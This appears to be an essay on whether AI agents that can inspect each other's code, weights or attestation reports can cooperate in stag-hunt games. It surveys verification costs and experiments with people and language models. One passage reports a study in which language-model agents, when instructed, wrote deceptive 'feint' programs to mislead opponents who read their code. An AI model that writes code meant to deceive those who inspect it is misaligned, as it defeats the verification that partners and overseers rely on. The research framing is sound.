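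Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how much less effort formal verification now takes. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Anthropic's model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Claude proved that 239 of the test programs finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains.

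The proofs run to 180 million lines, almost 1.5 million per library, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). No person needs to read them. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) points out that a small checking program rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the model that wrote the proof sometimes makes things up. This suits players who don't trust each other, because one player's AI can write the proof and the other player can run the checker.

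The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates the change, because the seL4 proofs establish what the system does, while these proofs establish only that a program doesn't crash. Another project, by Theorem, gives a more direct measure. Theorem's researchers spent about two person-days supervising an AI that translated 1,276 statements from a textbook on formal proof into another proof language and verified the result. They estimate the same job would take 2.75 person-years by hand.

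The Anthropic proofs cover compiled code, which matters because an attestation report contains the hash of the compiled file. The proofs assume a particular model of a RISC-V processor, but most servers use x86 processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, so that gap is also closing.

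A program can be proved to meet a specification that is itself wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the hard part is now stating correctly what the code should do, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, warns that verified systems can still have bugs. The stag program is unusually easy to specify. It should stop within a second, output "stag" or "hare", and output "stag" exactly when it has received a valid report from a machine running the same program. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the hardware that signs the report.

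### Two firms and a shared project

Suppose two delivery firms can build a joint depot. Each gains $40,000 if both commit and nothing if it commits alone, and each can earn $30,000 by extending its own depot instead. These are the main table's payoffs, with one unit worth $10,000. Cooperation therefore earns each firm an extra $10,000. Each firm uses an AI agent with 13 billion weights to decide, and firm A inspects firm B's agent. The costs below assume $3 an hour to rent a graphics processor and $150 an hour for an engineer's time.

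| Method | Cost | Who pays | What firm A still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Under 1 cent | B | Whether those weights are running |
| Attestation | Under $1, even if it doubles the running time | B | Whether B has tampered with the machine |
| Replay of 300 tokens | Under 1 cent | A | Whether the model differs only in this choice |
| Derivation test | Probably a few dollars | A | What later training changed |
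| Proof of one decision (zkLLM) | $1.49 | B | What the agent will do afterwards |
| Proof of three test hunts (Liang and colleagues) | 33 cents | B | Whether the tested model is the one that decides |
| Proof of 1,000 fine-tuning steps, at 249 seconds each | $208 | B | What the training taught the model |
| Reading a 20-line program | $150 | A | Whether that program is running |

Every method in the table costs far less than $10,000. Each also costs less than $2,500, the point at which an inspector's costs would stop stag from being risk-dominant, according to the earlier calculation.

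Costs that fall on firm B do even less harm. Let *c* be what checking costs firm A and *d* what firm B spends on evidence whenever it hunts stag, both measured in units of $10,000. The same comparison of losses then makes stag risk-dominant when

*c* < (1 − *d*)/4.

One dollar spent by firm A therefore counts as much as four spent by firm B. If checking is almost free, as it is for zero-knowledge proofs, firm B can spend nearly its whole gain from cooperation on evidence before hare becomes risk-dominant. Firm B needs to be slightly more confident that firm A will look, because it loses the money if firm A hunts hare anyway. With the $208 proof, the confidence it needs rises from 75% to 75.5%.

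Engineering is likely to cost more than computing. Two weeks of an engineer's time to set up attestation comes to $12,000, which is more than firm B gains from a single project. The firms can reuse the system, so it is worth the expense if they expect a second project or other partners. Reuse matters even more when the stakes are small. If one unit were worth $1, the $1.49 proof of a decision would cost more than the gain from cooperation, and the $208 proof of training would have to serve 2,080 hunts to bring its cost down to 10 cents per hunt. Hashes and attestation would still be affordable once someone had set them up.

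Besides the weights, the attestation report has to cover everything else that affects the choice of firm B's agent:

- **The system prompt.** One added sentence from firm B could tell the agent never to commit to joint projects.
- **Tools and stored records.** The agent may look up building costs or past dealings, and a false entry could make it choose its own depot.
- **Sampling settings.** A model that picks "stag" 80% of the time at one setting might pick it almost always at another.
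- **Adapters and later updates.** Any change to the weights gives a new hash. The firms should treat old evidence as void after an update and repeat the check just before each decision.
- **The software that acts on the choice.** Firm B could attest to an honest agent and then ignore it.

Firm A could easily overlook the possibility that firm B runs the attested agent for show while an employee signs the contracts. To prevent this, the protected area can create a signing key that never leaves it, and the firms can agree that only orders signed with that key release the money. Firm A then knows that the machine it checked is the one that commits firm B's $30,000 alternative to the joint depot.

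If a short program makes the decision, most of the items on the list no longer need checking. The program has no prompt, memory or random settings, and it needs a new check only when someone changes it. The agents' later decisions could still ruin the project, so it makes sense for the program to release the money in instalments, each after both firms have completed the previous stage of work. If one firm then stops halfway, its partner loses one instalment and the time already spent.

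## Experiments with people and language models

Two players who can verify each other's programs still have to decide how to act on what they find. Experiments show how people and language models respond to information about a partner, though that information is usually a promise or a record of past choices rather than code. The meaning of a rise in cooperation also depends on the game. In a stag hunt, it is evidence about players' confidence that their partner will cooperate, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it shows that something has curbed the temptation to defect.

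### Promises in a stag hunt

Charness recruited 252 students in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing partners. Most played a stag hunt with ten times Aumann's payoffs or one of two safer versions, whose assurance thresholds were 5/6 and 2/3. When Charness allowed messages, one student in each pair wrote on a slip of paper which animal she intended to hunt.

Clark and colleagues had 160 students in Manchester play ten rounds by computer, each time with a new partner. In the sessions with messages, both players announced their intentions at the same time. In one game, a player who hunted hare got 800 points whatever the partner did, and players who both hunted stag got 1,000 each. In the other, a player who hunted hare got 900 if the partner hunted stag and 700 if the partner also hunted hare, the same pattern as in Aumann's table.

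| Study and game | Messages | Both hunt stag |
|---|---|---|
| Charness, all three stag hunts | None | 16% |
| Charness, all three stag hunts | From one player, before she chooses | 86% |
| Charness, threshold of 5/6 | From one player, after she chooses | 38% |
| Clark and colleagues, fixed payoff for hare | None | 2% |
| Clark and colleagues, fixed payoff for hare | From both players, before they choose | 70% |
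| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's pattern | None | 5.5% |
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's pattern | From both players, before they choose | 18.5% |

The results supported Farrell's guess about timing. When senders had to choose an animal before writing the message, and receivers knew this, joint stag hunting fell from 86% to 38%. The 36 students in this treatment played in six separate groups. Two groups hunted stag almost every time, two soon settled on hare, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. With so few groups, Charness's strictest test found no significant difference between this treatment and the one without messages.

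His tables also suggest that promises worked more by leading senders to hunt stag than by helping receivers tell who would. Hare hunters made up 9% of senders when the message came first and 53% when the choice came first. In both cases nearly all stag hunters announced stag, but so did about two thirds of hare hunters (63% when the message came first and 66% when the choice did). By the earlier calculation for inspections that make errors, such a signal is far too weak to persuade a doubtful partner.

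A player who knows her partner will read her program is in a similar position to a sender who hasn't yet chosen between stag and hare. She has a reason to submit a program that plays stag because she expects it to influence him.

The students weren't keeping promises simply because they had made them. Charness ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same slips of paper, and only 7 of the 71 senders who promised to cooperate did so. Both players cooperated in 2% of pairs.

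Promises were much less effective in Manchester when the payoffs followed Aumann's pattern. After both players had announced stag, 96% of choices were stag in the game with a fixed payoff for hare, above the 80% needed to make stag the better choice. Under Aumann's pattern only 50% were stag, below the 87.5% needed, so the students who ignored the announcements were right to. Messages also raised the share of pairs with mismatched choices from 27% to 47%, leaving more players to hunt stag alone.

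The payoffs can't be the whole explanation. When Charness repeated this game in Barcelona with a written message from one player, both players chose stag in 84% of pairs. He suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that a handwritten promise may be more convincing, or that his students expected more of each other, but he couldn't tell which was responsible.

Clark and colleagues also tried a game in which a hare hunter prefers her partner to hunt hare too, so nobody has a motive to lie. Its threshold was 75%, lower than in their other two games. Even so, players announced stag only about half the time, and most ended up hunting hare. Honest messages helped them coordinate, but often on hare. When both players announced hare, they followed through in 21 of 22 cases. Clark and colleagues suspect that players settled for hare because two hare hunters got 90% of the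 payoff from a stag.

### Promises compared with past actions

*Do actions speak louder than words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2002) compared the effects of knowing what a partner did last time and hearing what he promises to do now, in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. Both kinds of information increased cooperation, coordination and players' earnings relative to the control treatment. Promises helped more than past actions in games where a player has reason to believe them, and less in games where she doesn't. This suggests that promises may help more than past actions in the main stag hunt, but less in a prisoner's dilemma.

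In a trust game, an investor can entrust money to another player, who is tempted to keep it. Bracht and Feltovich let investors receive a message from the other player, see that player's previous decision, or both. Seeing the decision substantially increased cooperation, while messages had little effect.

In *Words, Deeds and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich showed players both a partner's promise and his previous action. In one treatment, players also saw what he had promised his previous partner, which revealed whether he had lied. Outcomes improved when all the signals indicated the same action and got worse when they conflicted. A player who inspects a partner's code could face the same difficulty if the code indicates stag but the partner has chosen hare several times before.

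### Language models that read and write strategies

Reading a program gives much more direct evidence than a promise or a past action, if the reader understands it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models understand programs, using 239 that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

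This accuracy would be useful in a stag hunt. If the 12% error rate applied equally to cooperative and uncooperative programs, an inspector could rely on the prediction in the main game as long as she already thought her partner was at least 29% likely to cooperate. Newer models may well do better. But the people who wrote these programs weren't trying to mislead a reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten games of ten rounds. The agents saw the code their opponents had used in the previous game, and each new program could also read its opponent's current code. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to mislead their opponents wherever it helped.

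Only the agents told to deceive wrote feints regularly. A feint is a program designed mainly to mislead the other side. A second model identified the feints, so the count depends on its judgement. The deceivers didn't score much better than their opponents. The experiment shows that a model can write misleading code when asked, but not that it would do so unprompted. In a stag hunt, a hare hunter would have a reason to write a feint only under payoffs like Aumann's.

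The programs also inspected their opponents' code most in the first game and later relied more on how the opponents had played. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on short programs similar to tit for tat.

The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players can pick up coins that make the opponent lose points. Both games tempt players to defect, but players also need some assurance that the other will cooperate, as in Skyrms's repeated dilemma. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, two tit-for-tat players get 30 each and two defectors get 10 each. When a defector meets a tit-for-tat player, the defector gets 14 and the tit-for-tat player gets 9. Tit for tat is the better choice if the chance of meeting another tit-for-tat player is above 1/17. Because this threshold is so low, the experiment is a poor test of whether reading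 code can overcome serious doubt about the other player's cooperation.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in games where players were tempted to defect and had no programs to read. All six defected in four one-shot dilemmas. The models cooperated most when they could sign contracts that redistributed the payoffs, or delegate their choice to a mediator. Players knew the mediator's full plan in advance, including what it would do if only some of them delegated, so it worked much like a conditional program that everyone can read.

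### Strategies written in ordinary language

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces the code used in program games with short written documents, which likewise determine the players' choices. One player receives an endowment and either shares it equally or takes it all, then the two swap roles. As judge, Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' documents and decides what the first player's strategy requires.

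Nine strategies played each other and themselves. Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, finished first with 59.06 points. A strategy that always takes finished last with 40.43. Two other judge models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with the original judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. All the disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a strategy was too generous to defectors.

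Taking always gives a higher payoff than sharing if the other player's decision is fixed, so the game is about temptation. But choosing which document to submit resembles choosing between a proof searcher and an always-hare program. Two players who always take are also in equilibrium, but Glass argues that players who are even slightly uncertain about their opponents wouldn't choose to always take.

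When two Mirrors meet, each shares if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent with their instructions. Proof searchers and simulators have their own ways of resolving this circularity, but here the judge model decided that both would share. Glass attributes this result to the judge rather than the strategies, so a player who relied on it would need to know which judge her partner was using.

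Earlier attempts with code were less successful. Glass describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three ignored it and played at random.

### Stag hunts between language models

Several groups of researchers have had language models play stag hunts in which players could see messages or past actions, but not each other's strategies. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), four models played together. According to a later paper, cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% when each model could send a single word before choosing.

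That later paper, *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), examined what could undo this success. Each of four models got 10 if all of them hunted stag, a hare hunter got 3, and anyone who hunted stag in a failed hunt got nothing. Hunting stag was therefore the better choice for a model that was more than 30% sure the other three would do the same. Each condition had 20 trials of five rounds. Some trials limited which messages the models saw. In a ring, each model saw messages only from its two neighbours, while in a star, one central model saw all the messages and the others saw only the central model's.

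| Messages each model saw | All four hunt stag, models told who sees what | All four hunt stag, models not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| The central model's only | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues suggest that models told about the limits cooperated less because they lacked assurance about players they couldn't hear from. A similar lack of assurance prevents cooperation in the electronic mail game. However, the prompts that left out the limits also left out the number of players, so a model might not have accounted for the fourth player. These prompts raised cooperation from 70% to 100% even when every player saw every message, so some of the difference must come from the wording.

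El Mir and colleagues also made one model always announce stag and hunt hare, so that the stag hunt had to fail. The other models chose stag 98% of the time in the first round, but only 43% after they had seen the betrayal and 38% in the fifth round. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good and earned 2.42 per round. Qwen and Llama earned 0.45 because they often kept hunting stag, even though they had accurate information about their partner.

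Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, tested seven models, each in groups of identical copies that chose one after another. The simulator secretly reversed some copies' choices, both in the public record and in the hunt itself. In the main comparison, a hunt succeeded if at least three of the five copies hunted stag. When one copy's choices were reversed, 97% of hunts succeeded. When four copies' choices were reversed, only 12% did, although the original choices would have succeeded 78% of the time.

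Most of this collapse comes directly from the simulator reversing the models' choices. If all five models choose stag and the simulator reverses four of those choices, only one stag hunter is left. The rate at which the models themselves chose stag fell much more gradually. A player could therefore predict her partner's model's choice exactly and still hunt alone, because other software changes that choice before it takes effect. An attestation report that covers only the model would also miss this change.

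Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, varied how many past actions players could see. Ten copies of a small Qwen model played 20 rounds of each of six games, in 1,080 runs. By default, each copy saw only its own past actions and a summary of how the group had done. The researchers then added between 0 and 90 links, each of which let one copy see another's past actions. With 90 links, every copy could see every other copy's actions.

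More information made the group do worse in games that tempted players to free-ride or crowd each other out. In a public-goods game, the copies did best with no links, apparently because seeing others contribute little encouraged them to do the same. Results in the stag hunt were the same at almost every level of information, because the copies caught the stag even with very little. Ilami and Heydari included the game as a control for this reason. It doesn't show whether information can lead hunters to choose stag when they would otherwise choose hare.

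### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment seems to combine a stag hunt with players who can read each other's code or weights. The closest is *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In that study, two o4-mini agents took turns rewriting their programs after reading each other's code. They played games in which both always receive the same payoff, including one called the Climbing Game:

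| | Partner chooses 1 | Partner chooses 2 | Partner chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Choose 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Choose 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Neither player can gain by deviating from the best outcome, but aiming for it is risky. A player who thinks her partner will choose either 1 or 2 should choose 1 only if she is at least 77% sure that he will too, since otherwise 3 is safer. The agents immediately reached the outcome that pays 11 each and stayed there.

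This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that reading code caused the success. Lin and colleagues report no comparison in which the agents couldn't see each other's programs. An agent that only responded to its partner's code would also tend to stay at 7 if the partner had started with 2. The immediate success suggests the agents may have been aiming for the best outcome from the start.

A proper test would have each player write a program for a stag hunt, without seeing the partner's program first. Researchers would then vary what the programs receive before they choose:

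- **A blank file.** This is the control, since the players still write programs but can't make them depend on the partner.
- **A promise.** The partner writes one sentence about what the program will do.
- **A record.** The program sees what its partner did in its last ten hunts.
- **The partner's code.** Each program can read or run the other.
- **The partner's weights.** Here each player submits a language model and its prompt, and its partner can run a copy before choosing.

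Players would know in advance which of these their programs will receive, because readable code can change what people submit as well as how programs respond to it. Another condition could let only one program read the other, and half of the partners would be told about it. All prompts should give the same information about the number of players and the payoffs, to avoid the ambiguity in the ring and star experiments.

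A pilot could find payoffs at which most players with blank files hunt hare, so that there is room for improvement. The researchers should then compare a fixed payoff for hare with Aumann's pattern, which gives players a reason to write misleading programs. Some groups should also start after several rounds of hunting hare, because a method that works among newcomers may not help players who already expect others to hunt hare.

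Before and after the programs run, players should estimate how likely their partner is to hunt stag. Researchers could also fix some partners' choices in advance and count how often players mistake a hare hunter for a stag hunter or the reverse. If players predict these partners well but still submit always-hare programs, inspection has provided information without solving the problem of which equilibrium to choose. If they submit conditional programs that don't recognize each other, the problem is compatibility. If they succeed with code but not with weights, the obstacle is predicting what a trained model will do.

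About 62 separate pairs in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in joint stag hunting from 35% to 60%. For language models, the pairs shouldn't be 62 runs of one model with the same prompt, since such runs may be nearly identical. Pairing different models would also make the test more realistic, because a model paired with a copy of itself can often predict what its partner will do without reading anything.
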